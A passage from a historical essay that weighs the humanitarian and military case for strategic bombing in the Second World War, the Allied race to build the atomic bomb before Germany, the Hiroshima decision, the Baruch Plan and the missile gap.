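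The plan relied on a bombsight developed for the US Navy by Carl Norden, a Dutch engineer. Without air resistance, a bomb dropped from 20,000 feet (6,100 metres) would take about 35 seconds to fall. An aircraft flying at 400 kilometres an hour covers nearly four kilometres in that time, so the crew has to release the bomb that far short of the target. Norden's sight was a mechanical computer with a telescope steadied by a gyroscope. The bombardier entered the height and airspeed and adjusted the controls until the crosshairs stayed on the target. From those adjustments the sight calculated the aircraft's speed over the ground and its sideways drift, steered the aircraft through the autopilot and released the bombs. An error of 2% in the speed would shift where the bombs landed by nearly 80 metres.

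Norden may have had his own humanitarian rationale. In his 2011 talk *The Strange Tale of the Norden Bombsight*, Malcolm Gladwell describes him as a committed Christian who believed accurate bombing would minimize the suffering of war.

### What the British expected and what happened

By 1937, British officials expected a German air offensive to last 60 days, kill 600,000 people and injure 1.2 million, according to Richard Titmuss's official history, *Problems of Social Policy* (1950). They based these totals on 50 casualties per ton of bombs, a ratio taken from a small number of raids in the First World War. Psychiatrists also warned of millions of cases of acute panic.

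Fear of bombing was among the reasons the British government gave way to Hitler over Czechoslovakia in 1938. The bomber helped to deter a war for a year, an effect Nobel might have recognised, but it did so by deterring the side that was resisting aggression.

In the Blitz, from September 1940 to May 1941, German bombing killed about 43,000 British civilians, or roughly 170 a day, compared with the forecast 10,000 a day. Douhet had also been wrong to dismiss air defence. Military History Matters' *The Command of the Air by Giulio Douhet* describes how early warning and well-directed fighters inflicted such losses that the Germans switched to bombing at night. The bombers then got through, but about a million Londoners volunteered for civil defence and other work, and the city kept going. In Plymouth and other badly hit towns, thousands of people walked out to the countryside each evening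 to sleep, but most came back to work in the morning.

### Precision over Germany

The Americans began bombing from England in August 1942. A few weeks later their planners conceded in *AWPD 42 Tab C* that there had been too few raids to measure accuracy, but still considered it established that precise bombing from 20,000 to 25,000 feet was "perfectly feasible".

The United States Strategic Bombing Survey (1945), a government inquiry with about 1,150 staff, later examined German factories and records and interviewed the surviving leaders. It found that over the whole war only about 20% of the bombs aimed at precision targets fell within 1,000 feet (305 metres) of the aiming point. If the misses had scattered evenly, as in the formula for guided bombs, half would have landed within about 540 metres, and any one bomb would have had about a 1 in 460 chance of landing within 30 metres.

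The bombsight worked well in clear air over an undefended range. Over Germany, cloud and smoke hid the target, and anti-aircraft fire made crews hurry. Bombers also had to fly in wide formations to protect each other from fighters, and when a formation dropped its bombs together, the bombs covered an area about as wide as the formation.

Choosing the right industry to bomb was also hard. About half of Germany's ball bearings came from around the town of Schweinfurt, so the planners thought it was an ideal target. Bombers attacked it on 17 August 1943, losing 36 of 200 aircraft, and again on 14 October, losing 62 of 228. Production at Schweinfurt fell to about a third of its earlier level after the first raid, but the Germans redesigned machines to use other bearings, drew on stocks and dispersed the industry. The Survey found no evidence that the attacks had a measurable effect on essential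 war production.

Planners left Germany's electricity supply alone because they thought the Germans could easily switch power between regions. The Survey concluded that the planners were wrong, and that destroying power stations would probably have done serious damage. The Tactical School's theory may have been sound about economies in general, but planners could use it only if they knew which factory a particular enemy could not do without.

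### How precision became fire

The RAF gave up on precision bombing first. It tried daylight raids on industrial targets in 1940, lost too many aircraft, and switched to attacking oil and aircraft plants at night. In August 1941 a British civil servant, David Butt, compared crews' reports with photographs taken from their aircraft. Only about one in three of the crews who believed they had attacked their target had come within five miles of it. The RAF could not reliably hit anything smaller than a city at night, and in February 1942 the Air Staff directed its bombers mainly against the morale of industrial workers.

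On this account, the British bombed cities because they could hit nothing smaller. *The Pre-History of Royal Air Force Area Bombing* disputes this, arguing that the precise targets of 1939 and 1940 were a brief exception to a preference Trenchard had established long before. An RAF staff exercise from 1933, reprinted in the dissertation, is good evidence for this argument. Its author assumed that Britain was at war with a confederation of western European states, and concluded that material damage alone could not beat the enemy in a reasonable time. Bombers should therefore disrupt daily life until civilians found it intolerable, which meant choosing targets in crowded areas. Both explanations seem partly right. Bombing was too inaccurate to target factories, but that did not oblige the government to put so much of its war effort into bombing something else, and Trenchard's theory gave it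 a reason to continue.

The government had contrary evidence from its own cities. Researchers who studied the raids on Hull and Birmingham found no sign of mass panic. But in March 1942 Churchill's scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, cited their work to support a plan to destroy the houses of about a third of the German population. He argued that losing a home damages morale more than anything else.

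The Americans took longer to abandon precision. In Europe they still named railway yards and factories as their targets, but they often bombed through cloud by radar, and the bombs fell all over the surrounding city. Over Japan the change was more abrupt. Hansell, the former Tactical School lecturer, led the first raids from the Mariana Islands in November 1944. His new B-29 bombers flew at about 30,000 feet, in winds that could exceed 200 kilometres an hour, and on average fewer than 10% of their bombs hit the target area. In January 1945 Henry Arnold, the commander of the air forces, replaced him with Curtis LeMay.

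LeMay at first did little better with the same methods. On the night of 9 March he sent his bombers over Tokyo at an average of about 7,000 feet, and they dropped 1,667 tons of incendiaries. The fires burned 39 square kilometres of the most crowded part of the city and killed at least 80,000 people, probably about 100,000. Over the next nine days his crews also burned parts of Nagoya, Osaka and Kobe.

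The idea of burning Japanese cities predated LeMay's raids. In 1943 American engineers had built copies of Japanese houses in the Utah desert to find out which incendiaries burned them best. There was an industrial argument for burning Tokyo, since workshops and factories with fewer than 250 workers produced about half of the city's industrial output, and many of them stood among houses. But by the end of the war B-29 crews had aimed 104,000 tons of bombs at 66 cities and only about 33,000 tons at aircraft factories, refineries, arsenals and other industrial targets.

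The short-war argument survived the failure of precision bombing and probably made it easier to start bombing cities. Commanders who believed they were saving lives by ending the war had a reason to try whatever seemed likely to end it next, and they had a very expensive, unproven bomber force. When crews missed the factories, commanders could keep the goal of a quick victory and choose a bigger target. The Tactical School had opposed attacks on civilians partly because it thought such attacks were inefficient. Once precision bombing also proved inefficient, only the moral objection was left, and commanders gave it little weight.

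### People under the bombs

Douhet was roughly right about physical destruction, at least where fire took hold. The Tokyo raid burned more than twice as much ground per ton of bombs as he had assumed. The Allies also dropped enough bombs to test his theory. He imagined a force dropping about 1,000 tons a day, and he thought that a few days of this might be enough. The Allies dropped 1.36 million tons on Germany, the equivalent of more than 1,300 such days.

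The Survey estimated that bombing killed at least 305,000 people in Germany, including foreigners and soldiers in the bombed cities, and left 7.5 million homeless. Later estimates of the deaths range from about 350,000 to 600,000. Morale also suffered. The Survey questioned a cross-section of people in western and southern Germany and found that they had lost faith in victory and in their leaders. It concluded that they would have voted to leave the war well before the surrender if they had been free to.

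But they had no such vote, and German police arrested about one person in a thousand for a political offence in 1944. Most people kept going to work. Before the autumn of 1944, a city's output typically recovered within a few weeks of a raid, partly because the big factories stood on the outskirts while the bombs fell on the centre. Germany's air force accepted 39,807 new aircraft in 1944, up from 15,596 in 1942.

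In Japan the Survey traced the loss of hope almost month by month:

| Date | Share of Japanese who thought victory impossible or defeat probable |
|---|---|
| June 1944 | 2% |
| December 1944 | 10% |
| March 1945 | 19% |
| June 1945 | 46% |
| Just before the surrender | 68% |

More than half of these pessimists gave air attack as their main reason, even without counting the atomic bombs. By the end of the war, 64% of the population felt personally unable to go on. Yet the Survey thought most of them would have "passively faced death" if the emperor had ordered them to continue. People answered these questions after the defeat, when pessimism was easier to admit.

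The airmen were right that bombing would frighten and exhaust people, and that many would stop believing in victory. They were wrong that civilians would then make their governments stop fighting. Douhet imagined a population with nothing to lose by revolting, but a family whose house had burned down needed food, clothing and somewhere to sleep, and usually had to get them from the state. Anyone who rebelled also faced the police. Leaders who expected to lose their power, and perhaps their lives, in a defeat had little reason to give in because their people were suffering. The British could have pressed their government for peace much more safely, but most did not want to.

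A defender of Douhet could reply that nobody tried his plan as he wrote it. He wanted an overwhelming attack with poison gas in the first days of a war, but the Allies built up their bombing over years, which gave Germany time to adapt. The raids on Hamburg in July and August 1943 offer some support for this argument. They killed about 37,000 people, and Albert Speer, the armaments minister, told Hitler that a series of such attacks might end the war quickly. The RAF could not repeat them fast enough to test his prediction. But LeMay's crews burned four of Japan's largest cities within ten days in March 1945, and Japan fought on until August, when two atomic bombs and a Soviet attack came within days of each other.

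### What bombing did achieve

The case for the bombers is stronger when it rests on damage to industry rather than to morale. From May 1944 the Allies concentrated on the plants that made synthetic oil from coal. By September the plants' monthly output had fallen from 316,000 tons to 17,000, and their output of aviation fuel from 175,000 tons in April to 5,000. Fuel shortages cut training flights short, and early in 1945 Soviet forces overran 1,200 German tanks that had run out of fuel. The oil plants also supplied nitrogen for explosives, so by the end of the war German factories were packing shells partly with rock salt.

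This took repeated attacks as well as good targeting. The Leuna plant, the largest, restarted within days or weeks of most early attacks, and it took 22 attacks and 6,552 bomber flights to hold it to an average of 9% of its capacity. Attacks on railways and canals did even more damage. Weekly freight loadings fell from about 900,000 wagons in August 1944 to 214,000 in early March 1945, and factories ran out of coal. The Survey called Allied air power "decisive" in western Europe, and judged that German armies would have had to stop effective fighting within a few months even if Germany itself had not been invaded.

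Even when bombs missed, the raids forced Germany to divert weapons to air defence. Richard Overy, in *Why the Allies Won* (1995), estimates that by 1944 air defence was taking about a third of Germany's output of heavy guns and a fifth of its heavy ammunition. Those guns could otherwise have fired at Soviet tanks. Most German fighters were also at home, and the American escorts that arrived in early 1944 shot them down faster than Germany could train new pilots. Adam Tooze argues in *The Wages of Destruction* (2006) that the Survey undervalued some of the city raids too. German arms production grew rapidly until the RAF attacked the Ruhr in the spring of 1943, then barely grew for the rest of the year. If he is right, the later rise in production is poor evidence that the raids failed, because production would have risen further without them.

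Counting the deaths can even support the argument that bombing saves lives by shortening wars. Bombing killed at least 305,000 people in Germany and more than 100,000 in France and Italy, and the Allies lost about 158,000 airmen. Rüdiger Overmans, in *Deutsche militärische Verluste im Zweiten Weltkrieg* (1999), puts German military deaths at close to 300,000 or more a month in early 1945. At that rate, ending the war two months sooner would have saved roughly as many German soldiers as the number of people who died in the bombing campaign, in addition to Allied soldiers and prisoners in the camps. Bombing may well have shortened the war by that much.

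This is a better defense of the campaign as a whole than of the burning of cities, because most of the measurable benefit came from the attacks on oil and transport and from the air battle. In Japan the city raids look even less necessary. Submarines, aircraft and mines had already cut off most of its imports, so many of the bombed factories had little left to work with. The Survey calculated that 650 B-29 flights with 5,200 tons of bombs could have cut Japan's railways at their weakest points and stopped nearly all movement of coal. The raids on cities used twenty times that tonnage. But the railway attack would also have kept food from people who were already hungry, and the Survey's staff thought city raids should accompany it.

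### Later tests

In *Bombing to Win* (1996), the political scientist Robert Pape examined more than thirty air campaigns from 1917 to 1991. He distinguished *punishment*, which increases the war's harm to civilians, from *denial*, which convinces a government that its military plans cannot succeed. He found that punishment with conventional bombs almost never made a government give up anything important. Denial sometimes did, usually when ground forces were ready to exploit it.

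Pape had to judge each campaign's purpose and success himself, and critics disputed some of those judgements. Michael Horowitz and Dan Reiter tested the idea statistically in *When Does Aerial Bombing Work?* (2001), using attempts at coercion from the air between 1917 and 1999. After allowing for other differences between the cases, they found that attempts were more likely to succeed when the target's armed forces were more vulnerable, but that the vulnerability of its civilians had no detectable effect.

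Both studies may miss governments that were frightened into yielding before the first bomb fell. Some cases also look better for the airmen. The Netherlands surrendered in May 1940 after German bombers destroyed the centre of Rotterdam and threatened Utrecht, although German troops were already deep inside the country. Serbia gave up Kosovo in 1999 after 78 days of bombing without a NATO ground invasion, though it had also lost hope of Russian help and may have feared that an invasion was coming. Air University's *William Mitchell an Amazing Yet Flawed Air Theorist* counts the 1991 Gulf War as the only major case in which Mitchell's forecast of shorter wars came true. That war was short, but the bombing fell heavily on Iraq's army, which a large ground force then attacked.

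A deeper problem with comparing campaigns is that governments tend to bomb hardest where the enemy is most stubborn, so bombing could seem to fail even if it worked. Melissa Dell and Pablo Querubin avoided this problem in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (2018). During the Vietnam War, American officials answered 169 questions about conditions in each South Vietnamese hamlet. A computer combined the answers into a score from 1 to 5, but planners saw only the score rounded to a whole number. A hamlet that scored 2.49 therefore looked less secure than one that scored 2.51, and was more likely to be bombed, even though the two were practically identical.

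Dell and Querubin compared hamlets just below and just above these cut-offs, which isolated the effect of the bombing much as a randomised trial would. The bombing strengthened the communist insurgents. An average amount of bombing, compared with none, raised the chance that a hamlet had a local guerrilla squad by about 27 percentage points, in a sample where 38% had one. People in the bombed hamlets also took less part in non-communist civic groups. The United States was trying to win these villagers' loyalty, and the bombing was much lighter than at Hamburg or Tokyo, so the result does not carry over directly to a war between industrial states. Still, the planners in Vietnam had expected frightened civilians to react much as Trenchard had predicted, and in these hamlets more of them joined the insurgents instead.

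## The atomic bomb: building it before Germany did

The physicists who first urged Britain and the United States to build an atomic bomb feared that Germany would build one, and they wanted their own side to have one too, to deter Germany from using it. They did not promise that it would end a war quickly, as the airmen had said bombing cities would. The physicists' premise turned out to be false, because Germany never came close to a bomb. Nobody in Britain or America could have known that in 1940, but the Americans kept working on the bomb after they found out.

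### A pound of uranium

When a neutron hits a nucleus of uranium-235, the nucleus splits, releases energy and throws out two or three more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. In a small lump, most neutrons escape through the surface and the reaction dies out. Above a *critical mass*, enough neutrons hit other nuclei for the reaction to grow. If the number of splitting nuclei doubles at each step, about 80 doublings will split a kilogram of uranium in less than a millionth of a second.

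Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, asked how much separated uranium-235 a bomb would need. In *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, they put the amount at about one pound. About 65 kilograms of natural uranium contain that much, so they thought a plant might separate it in several months and be too small to attract attention.

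Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls told the British government that they had no evidence of a German project, but that it was "quite conceivable" Germany was already developing the weapon, because the underlying physics had been published. They argued that no shelter could protect large numbers of people from it, and that the best reply would be "a counter-threat with a similar bomb". If Britain waited for proof, it would be too late to start, so they recommended beginning at once, even if Britain never meant to attack anyone with the bomb. They expected the radioactivity to kill so many civilians that Britain might not want to use it at all.

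They had underestimated the critical mass. The Hiroshima bomb contained about 64 kilograms of enriched uranium, more than a hundred times their estimate. The error strengthened their case because it made a German bomb look easy to build and hide.

Seven months earlier, Albert Einstein had signed a letter to Roosevelt that the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard largely drafted. Einstein (1939), in *Letter from Albert Einstein to U.S. President Roosevelt*, warned that a single bomb carried by boat might destroy a port, and reported that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over. He asked only for a contact between the government and the physicists, a supply of ore, and money to speed up experiments, and did not mention a counter-threat, though people often describe the letter as the start of the American bomb project. Roosevelt set up a committee, which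 began with a grant of $6,000.

The British work probably mattered more. Frisch and Peierls's memorandum led to a government committee, whose report of summer 1941 significantly influenced the American programme, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*. Roosevelt approved a larger effort that October, and the army formally set up the Manhattan Project in August 1942.

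### Why the fear was reasonable

Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. The US Department of Energy's *Atomic Rivals and the ALSOS Mission* describes how Germany started a uranium research programme in April 1939 and banned exports of the metal. That month the chemist Paul Harteck told the German War Office that the first country to use a nuclear explosive would have an "unsurpassable advantage". In 1940 German armies captured a large stock of uranium in Belgium and, in Norway, the world's biggest producer of heavy water. A heavy-water reactor can run on natural uranium and turn some of it into plutonium, which also works in a bomb.

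In *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026) used the costs and timetable of the Manhattan Project to work out what Germany could have achieved. They conclude that Germany could not have built a uranium bomb. The American uranium separation plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, cost about $1.2 billion and by the end of the war used close to 1% of the country's electricity. Plutonium was cheaper. If Germany had begun a determined project by about mid-1940, it might have had a few plutonium bombs in 1944, though Popp and colleagues think success unlikely. So Frisch and Peierls wrote their warning at about the last moment when a German decision to build the bomb could have affected the war.

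General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, later said that without "positive knowledge to the contrary" he had to assume that Germany's best scientists had the full support of its government and industry. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History quotes him calling any other assumption "unsound and dangerous". That was sensible in 1942, because the Allies might lose the war if Germany alone built a bomb, while building one when Germany did not would waste a great deal of money.

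This reasoning left out what would happen to the bomb afterwards. If the Allies were wrong about Germany, they would still have created a weapon that other countries could copy. It also left out the alternative of trying to stop the German work directly. British commandos, Norwegian saboteurs and American bombers did attack the heavy-water plant in Norway, which slowed German reactor research.

### Germany's decision

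In December 1941, with the war in Russia going badly, the German army was ordered to stop research that would not produce results in time for the war. After a review in February 1942, it handed the uranium project to a civilian research council. That June, Werner Heisenberg, the project's leading physicist, met officials working for Albert Speer, the armaments minister, who wanted new weapons. The Max Planck Society's *German nuclear scientists express doubts about the feasibility of an atomic bomb* recounts that he was sceptical, and that the Germans then gave up on a bomb. Speer backed the V-2 rocket instead. Popp and colleagues put the rocket's cost at 2 billion marks and the wartime budget for uranium research at about 10 million.

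Historians disagree about whether the Germans ever tried to build a bomb. Mark Walker, the leading historian of the project, thinks it depends on what one means by "try". He argues that the state never made the necessary industrial effort, but that the scientists worked as hard as they could with what they had. Popp and colleagues reject the claim about the scientists. They find that nobody in the project did any serious work on plutonium or worked out how a bomb would explode, which Frisch and Peierls had done within days.

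Germany was not close to building a bomb. When it surrendered in May 1945, its researchers had still not built a reactor that could sustain a chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago had done in December 1942. The Manhattan Project began two months after Heisenberg's meeting with Speer's officials, so the Americans had no competitor by the time they were spending heavily to build the bomb first.

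### What the Allies could tell

Some of this was visible from abroad. Peierls read the German physics journals during the first years of the war, saw that so many of Germany's best physicists were publishing ordinary research, and concluded that the country had no crash programme. He and his colleague Klaus Fuchs reached similar conclusions in a report of August 1942. In March 1944 Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, noticed a German paper which suggested that the Germans did not know a point decisive for the American work, but he warned that it might be a deception. Popp and colleagues, who describe these documents, accept that no prudent intelligence officer would have relied on them.

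In an account from the Federation of American Scientists (1994), British scientists learned by the summer of 1943 that Germany would not get a bomb, but made little effort to tell the Americans, who did not believe them when told. If this account is right, the Allies could have known about this a year before they sent investigators into France.

Those investigators belonged to the Alsos mission, an army intelligence team that followed the advancing troops. In late November 1944 they found papers at the University of Strasbourg showing that the German work had not got beyond research. *The Race for the Bomb*, from the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, quotes the conclusion of Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific head, that Germany had not built a bomb and was unlikely to do so "in a reasonable time". The capture of most of Germany's uranium in April 1945 removed the last doubts.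 The Americans tested their first bomb, at the Trinity site in New Mexico, on 16 July, nearly eight months after the discovery at Strasbourg and ten weeks after Germany's surrender.

### Why the work went on

By mid-1944 the Manhattan Project employed about 125,000 people, and the officials who had authorised the spending needed results to justify it. In March 1945 the Under Secretary of War asked Groves whether anyone was "flinching" from using the bomb. Groves answered that holding back would ruin the reputations of everyone who had authorised the work. In *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb*, Byers (2002) quotes Groves's record of the conversation, in which the two men agreed that Germany's defeat would "remove the race element" but not "the necessity for going ahead".

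In May 1943 the committee overseeing the project was already discussing another target for the first bomb, a concentration of Japanese ships. It preferred Japan to Germany partly because it expected the Japanese to learn less from a bomb that failed to explode. Byers cites several historians who found no sign that officials ever systematically considered using the bomb in Europe. The German threat, then, had given officials a reason to build the bomb, but their plans for using it did not depend on that threat.

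Most of the scientists stayed too. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had joined the project to deter Hitler, explains in *Rotblat Account* why he left. At a dinner in March 1944 he heard Groves remark that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviet Union, then an American ally. He could also see how long the work was taking the Americans, even with all their resources, which made it unlikely that Germany would finish first. When he learned late in 1944 that the Germans had given up, he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

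Rotblat asked colleagues why they had not left the project as he had. Most often, they said they were curious whether their calculations were right. Some expected the bomb to save American lives in the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. He thought most were content to let others decide how to use their work. Richard Feynman, who was at Los Alamos, said much later that in the race to finish he had forgotten to think about why he joined.

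Rotblat's account of why he left, first published in 1985, may be too simple. Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, reports that Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, thinks the project pushed Rotblat out. Rotblat had kept his Polish nationality, his wife was trapped in Poland, and British officials wanted to remove foreigners from their team after a quarrel with Groves about French scientists. Rotblat had also stayed for about eight months after the dinner with Groves. His stated reason may still be true, but these facts weaken the contrast between one man of conscience and everyone else.

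Secrecy made it harder for others to leave as Rotblat had. Security officers forbade him to tell colleagues why. Stan Norris, Groves's biographer, writes in a comment on Wellerstein's article that Groves accepted the news about Germany by about the beginning of December 1944 and tried to limit who heard it. Seven scientists in Chicago recalled in June 1945 that they had lived in "constant apprehension" of German progress "to the last day of the European war". They apparently had not heard what Alsos found, or had not believed it.

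### How much say the builders had

The seven belonged to a committee under the physicist James Franck at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, where most of the reactor work was finished and people had time to think. In *The "Franck Report"* (1945), they proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, before representatives of many countries. They argued that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race and destroy the trust needed for an international agreement. They expected other countries to need three or four years to overcome the American lead. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

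The Franck Report also offered an argument for readers who thought an international agreement to control nuclear weapons was hopeless. If an arms race was inevitable, the United States should delay revealing the bomb for as long as possible, since other countries would work more slowly while they were unsure it could be built. The report admitted that the secret might leak anyway and that a delay could add to mistrust.

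Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June, where an aide falsely told him that Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, was out of town. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017) notes that nobody is sure whether Stimson ever saw it. Arthur Compton, who headed the Chicago laboratory, had attached a memo complaining that the committee ignored the lives the bomb might save, although the committee had discussed them.

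Compton also sat on a panel of four scientists, with Oppenheimer, Fermi and Ernest Lawrence, that advised the Interim Committee, which Stimson had formed to consider atomic policy. On 1 June the committee recommended using the bomb on Japan as soon as possible. Two weeks later Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945), in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons*, wrote that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They claimed no "special competence" in political or military questions. They also recommended that, before using the bomb, the United States tell the Soviet Union, France and China about it and invite their suggestions. The government followed the panel's advice on using the bomb but largely ignored its advice on consultation. At Potsdam in July, President Truman told Stalin only that the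 United States had a new and unusually destructive weapon.

Szilard tried to reach the White House. Roosevelt died in April 1945 before opening a letter from Einstein asking him to meet Szilard. Szilard did meet James Byrnes, soon to be Truman's Secretary of State, and recalled that Byrnes thought the bomb would make the Russians "more manageable". In July Szilard and 69 colleagues signed *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945). They wrote that the danger of a German atomic attack was over, and asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them.

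According to Mitchell's *The First Nuclear Protest*, Groves delayed the petition, and neither Truman nor Stimson saw it before Hiroshima. The signers did get part of what they had asked for when the Allies published surrender terms at Potsdam on 26 July, which Japan's prime minister dismissed. But the terms did not mention the bomb or promise that Japan could keep its emperor.

Compton also had 150 of the Chicago scientists polled. Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, reported these votes:

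| Proposed use | Share of votes |
|---|---|
| Whatever would bring surrender soonest at least cost to American forces | 15% |
| A military demonstration in Japan, then a chance to surrender before full use | 46% |
| A demonstration in America with Japanese observers, then a chance to surrender | 26% |
| A public demonstration but no military use | 11% |
| Secrecy and no use in this war | 2% |

Mitchell reads this as more than 80% support for a demonstration. The same result could equally mean that 61% accepted some military use in Japan, since nobody defined a "military demonstration". Still, only 15% chose roughly what happened, which was to leave the matter to military judgement.

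Even Truman may not have understood what he was approving. On 25 July he wrote in his journal that the target would be "a purely military one" and not women and children. Most historians have taken this as self-deception or a statement written for posterity. Wellerstein argues in *The Most Awful Responsibility* that Truman had misunderstood. He also doubts that Truman knew two bombs would fall in quick succession. On 10 August, the day after the second, Truman told his cabinet that he had ordered a halt because he did not like killing "all those kids".

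### Whether the bombings saved lives

After Germany surrendered, the main humanitarian argument for the bomb became that it would save lives by ending the war sooner, an argument airmen had made before. American forces planned to invade the southern Japanese island of Kyushu on 1 November 1945 and the plain around Tokyo the following spring. In *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb*, published in Harper's Magazine in 1947, Stimson recalled hearing that such operations might cause "over a million casualties, to American forces alone".

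The historian Barton Bernstein compared Stimson's figure of a million casualties with wartime documents in *A Postwar Myth: 500,000 U.S. Lives Saved* (1986). In June 1945 planners for the Joint Chiefs of Staff had estimated between 25,000 and 46,000 American deaths, depending on how many landings were needed. Stimson's figure included the wounded. At the planners' ratio of about one death in five casualties, it implied about 200,000 deaths, at least four times their highest estimate. Truman later gave an even higher figure, claiming to have saved half a million American lives.

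Bernstein's critics reply that the June figures were out of date by August. In *Downfall* (1999), Richard Frank uses intercepted messages to show that Japan was rapidly reinforcing Kyushu. The Americans had expected about 350,000 defenders there and later estimated well over 500,000. In a July study for the War Department, the physicist William Shockley suggested 400,000 to 800,000 American deaths and at least five million Japanese deaths. Stimson's number was therefore not absurd, though there is little evidence that it guided the decision.

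The bombs killed about 110,000 to 210,000 people in Hiroshima and Nagasaki by the end of 1945. (Hiroshima's memorial register now lists more than 350,000 names, but it includes survivors who died decades later.) Almost any estimate of the deaths from an invasion of Japan exceeds the 1945 toll if it includes Japanese deaths. The fighting on Okinawa alone killed about 12,500 Americans and perhaps 200,000 Japanese soldiers and Okinawan civilians.

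But the alternative to the bomb may not have been an invasion. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey concluded in 1946 that Japan would certainly have surrendered by the end of 1945, and probably by 1 November, even without the atomic bombs, Soviet entry into the war or an invasion. Bernstein later showed that the Survey's interviews with Japanese leaders gave weak support for such a confident claim. He thought Japan would probably, though not certainly, have surrendered before November if the Americans had kept up the blockade and bombing, waited for the Soviet attack and promised to keep the emperor.

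The Soviet Union declared war on 8 August and invaded Manchuria in the early hours of 9 August, between the two bombings. In *Racing the Enemy* (2005), Tsuyoshi Hasegawa argues that this did more than the bombs to bring about Japan's surrender. Japan's leaders had hoped that Moscow would help them negotiate better terms, and the invasion ended that hope. The six men who directed the war had not held an emergency meeting after Hiroshima, but they met on the morning of 9 August, after the Soviet attack.

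Frank and the Japanese historian Sadao Asada disagree, pointing out that on 8 August, before the Soviet invasion, Emperor Hirohito told his foreign minister that the new weapon meant the war had to end. They also argue that the bomb gave the army's leaders a way to surrender without admitting defeat in battle. Hasegawa replies that the government was still waiting for an answer from Moscow that day. The two shocks came so close together that historians cannot cleanly separate their effects. Nagasaki is the harder bombing to defend, because news of it arrived while the six members of the Supreme War Council were already meeting, and they remained split three to three on the terms of surrender until the emperor intervened that night.

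Even a short delay in ending the war could still have killed more people than the bombs did. Robert Newman, in *Truman and the Hiroshima Cult* (1995), estimated that the war was killing upwards of 250,000 people a month in 1945, most of them Asian civilians under Japanese occupation. At that rate, the bombs saved as many lives as they took if they shortened the war by two to four weeks. This is a better defence than Stimson's because it doesn't assume that an invasion would have happened. But it is shaky, since many of those deaths came from famine, which continued after Japan surrendered. The bombs also saved nobody if the Soviet attack alone would have ended the war within days.

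The bomb may have saved lives by shortening the war with Japan, but that would not support the argument for building it before Germany did. Nobody in 1940 proposed spending $2 billion for that purpose, and Frisch and Peierls had not foreseen the benefit.

### The attempt at international control

A lead over rivals might also have helped to bring the weapon under control. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr thought this should be tried before anyone used the bomb. In 1944 he urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about the project, hoping to prevent an arms race after the war. Roosevelt listened sympathetically, but Churchill angrily refused, and that September the two leaders formally rejected the idea.

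The government did not make a serious proposal until 1946. A group advising the State Department, with Oppenheimer as its main scientific voice, recommended an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and every plant capable of making bomb material. Inspectors would not have to judge whether a national plant was peaceful, because any such plant would be illegal. Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan to the United Nations in June. Baruch added that violators should be punished and that no country should be able to veto the punishment.

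The two sides could not agree on whether disarmament or inspection should come first. Under the Baruch Plan, the United States would give up its bombs only after the system of control was working. In the meantime, the Soviet Union would have to open its territory to inspectors and stop its own work, while the Americans kept their monopoly and the knowledge to rebuild their weapons if the agreement collapsed. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning nuclear weapons and destroying existing ones within three months, with inspection to be settled later. That would have required the Americans to disarm without knowing whether Stalin was cheating.

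In July, during the talks, the United States tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll. In December, Poland objected that it was no use adopting a report before the great powers agreed on the principle (UN Atomic Energy Commission, 1946). The commission still adopted Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with Poland and the Soviet Union abstaining, but the vote achieved nothing without Soviet consent.

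A better American offer might also have failed. Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb project within weeks of Hiroshima and was unlikely to let foreign inspectors into the Soviet Union. He also already knew a good deal about the American bomb. Fuchs, who had studied the German journals with Peierls, later worked at Los Alamos and passed its plutonium design to Soviet intelligence, and the first Soviet bomb was close to a copy. The Allies had been trying to stay ahead of a German project that barely existed, and their work gave the Soviet Union both a reason to build a bomb and a design for it.

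### The missile gap

About fifteen years after Heisenberg's meeting with Speer's officials, Americans again believed they were losing a race. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested a missile that could reach the United States, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The Gaither committee, a government panel, warned in November that the Soviet Union might soon have a decisive lead. Intelligence analysts then predicted that the Soviets would have hundreds of missiles by 1960 or 1961, enough to destroy most American bombers on the ground before they could retaliate.

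Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, was then a young analyst at RAND, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force. In *The Doomsday Machine* (2017) he recalls working seventy-hour weeks to prevent a surprise Soviet attack, and not joining the pension plan because he doubted he would live to collect it. In 1961 a new estimate, based largely on satellite photographs, showed how mistaken the fear had been. According to Ellsberg, the Soviet Union had four long-range missiles ready, while the United States had about forty. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had been bluffing when he boasted of turning out missiles like sausages.

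The numbers also undermined the theory behind the fear. Ellsberg and his colleagues had assumed that Soviet leaders wanted to be able to disarm the United States in a first strike, but the Soviets had not tried to build that ability during the few years when they might have achieved it.

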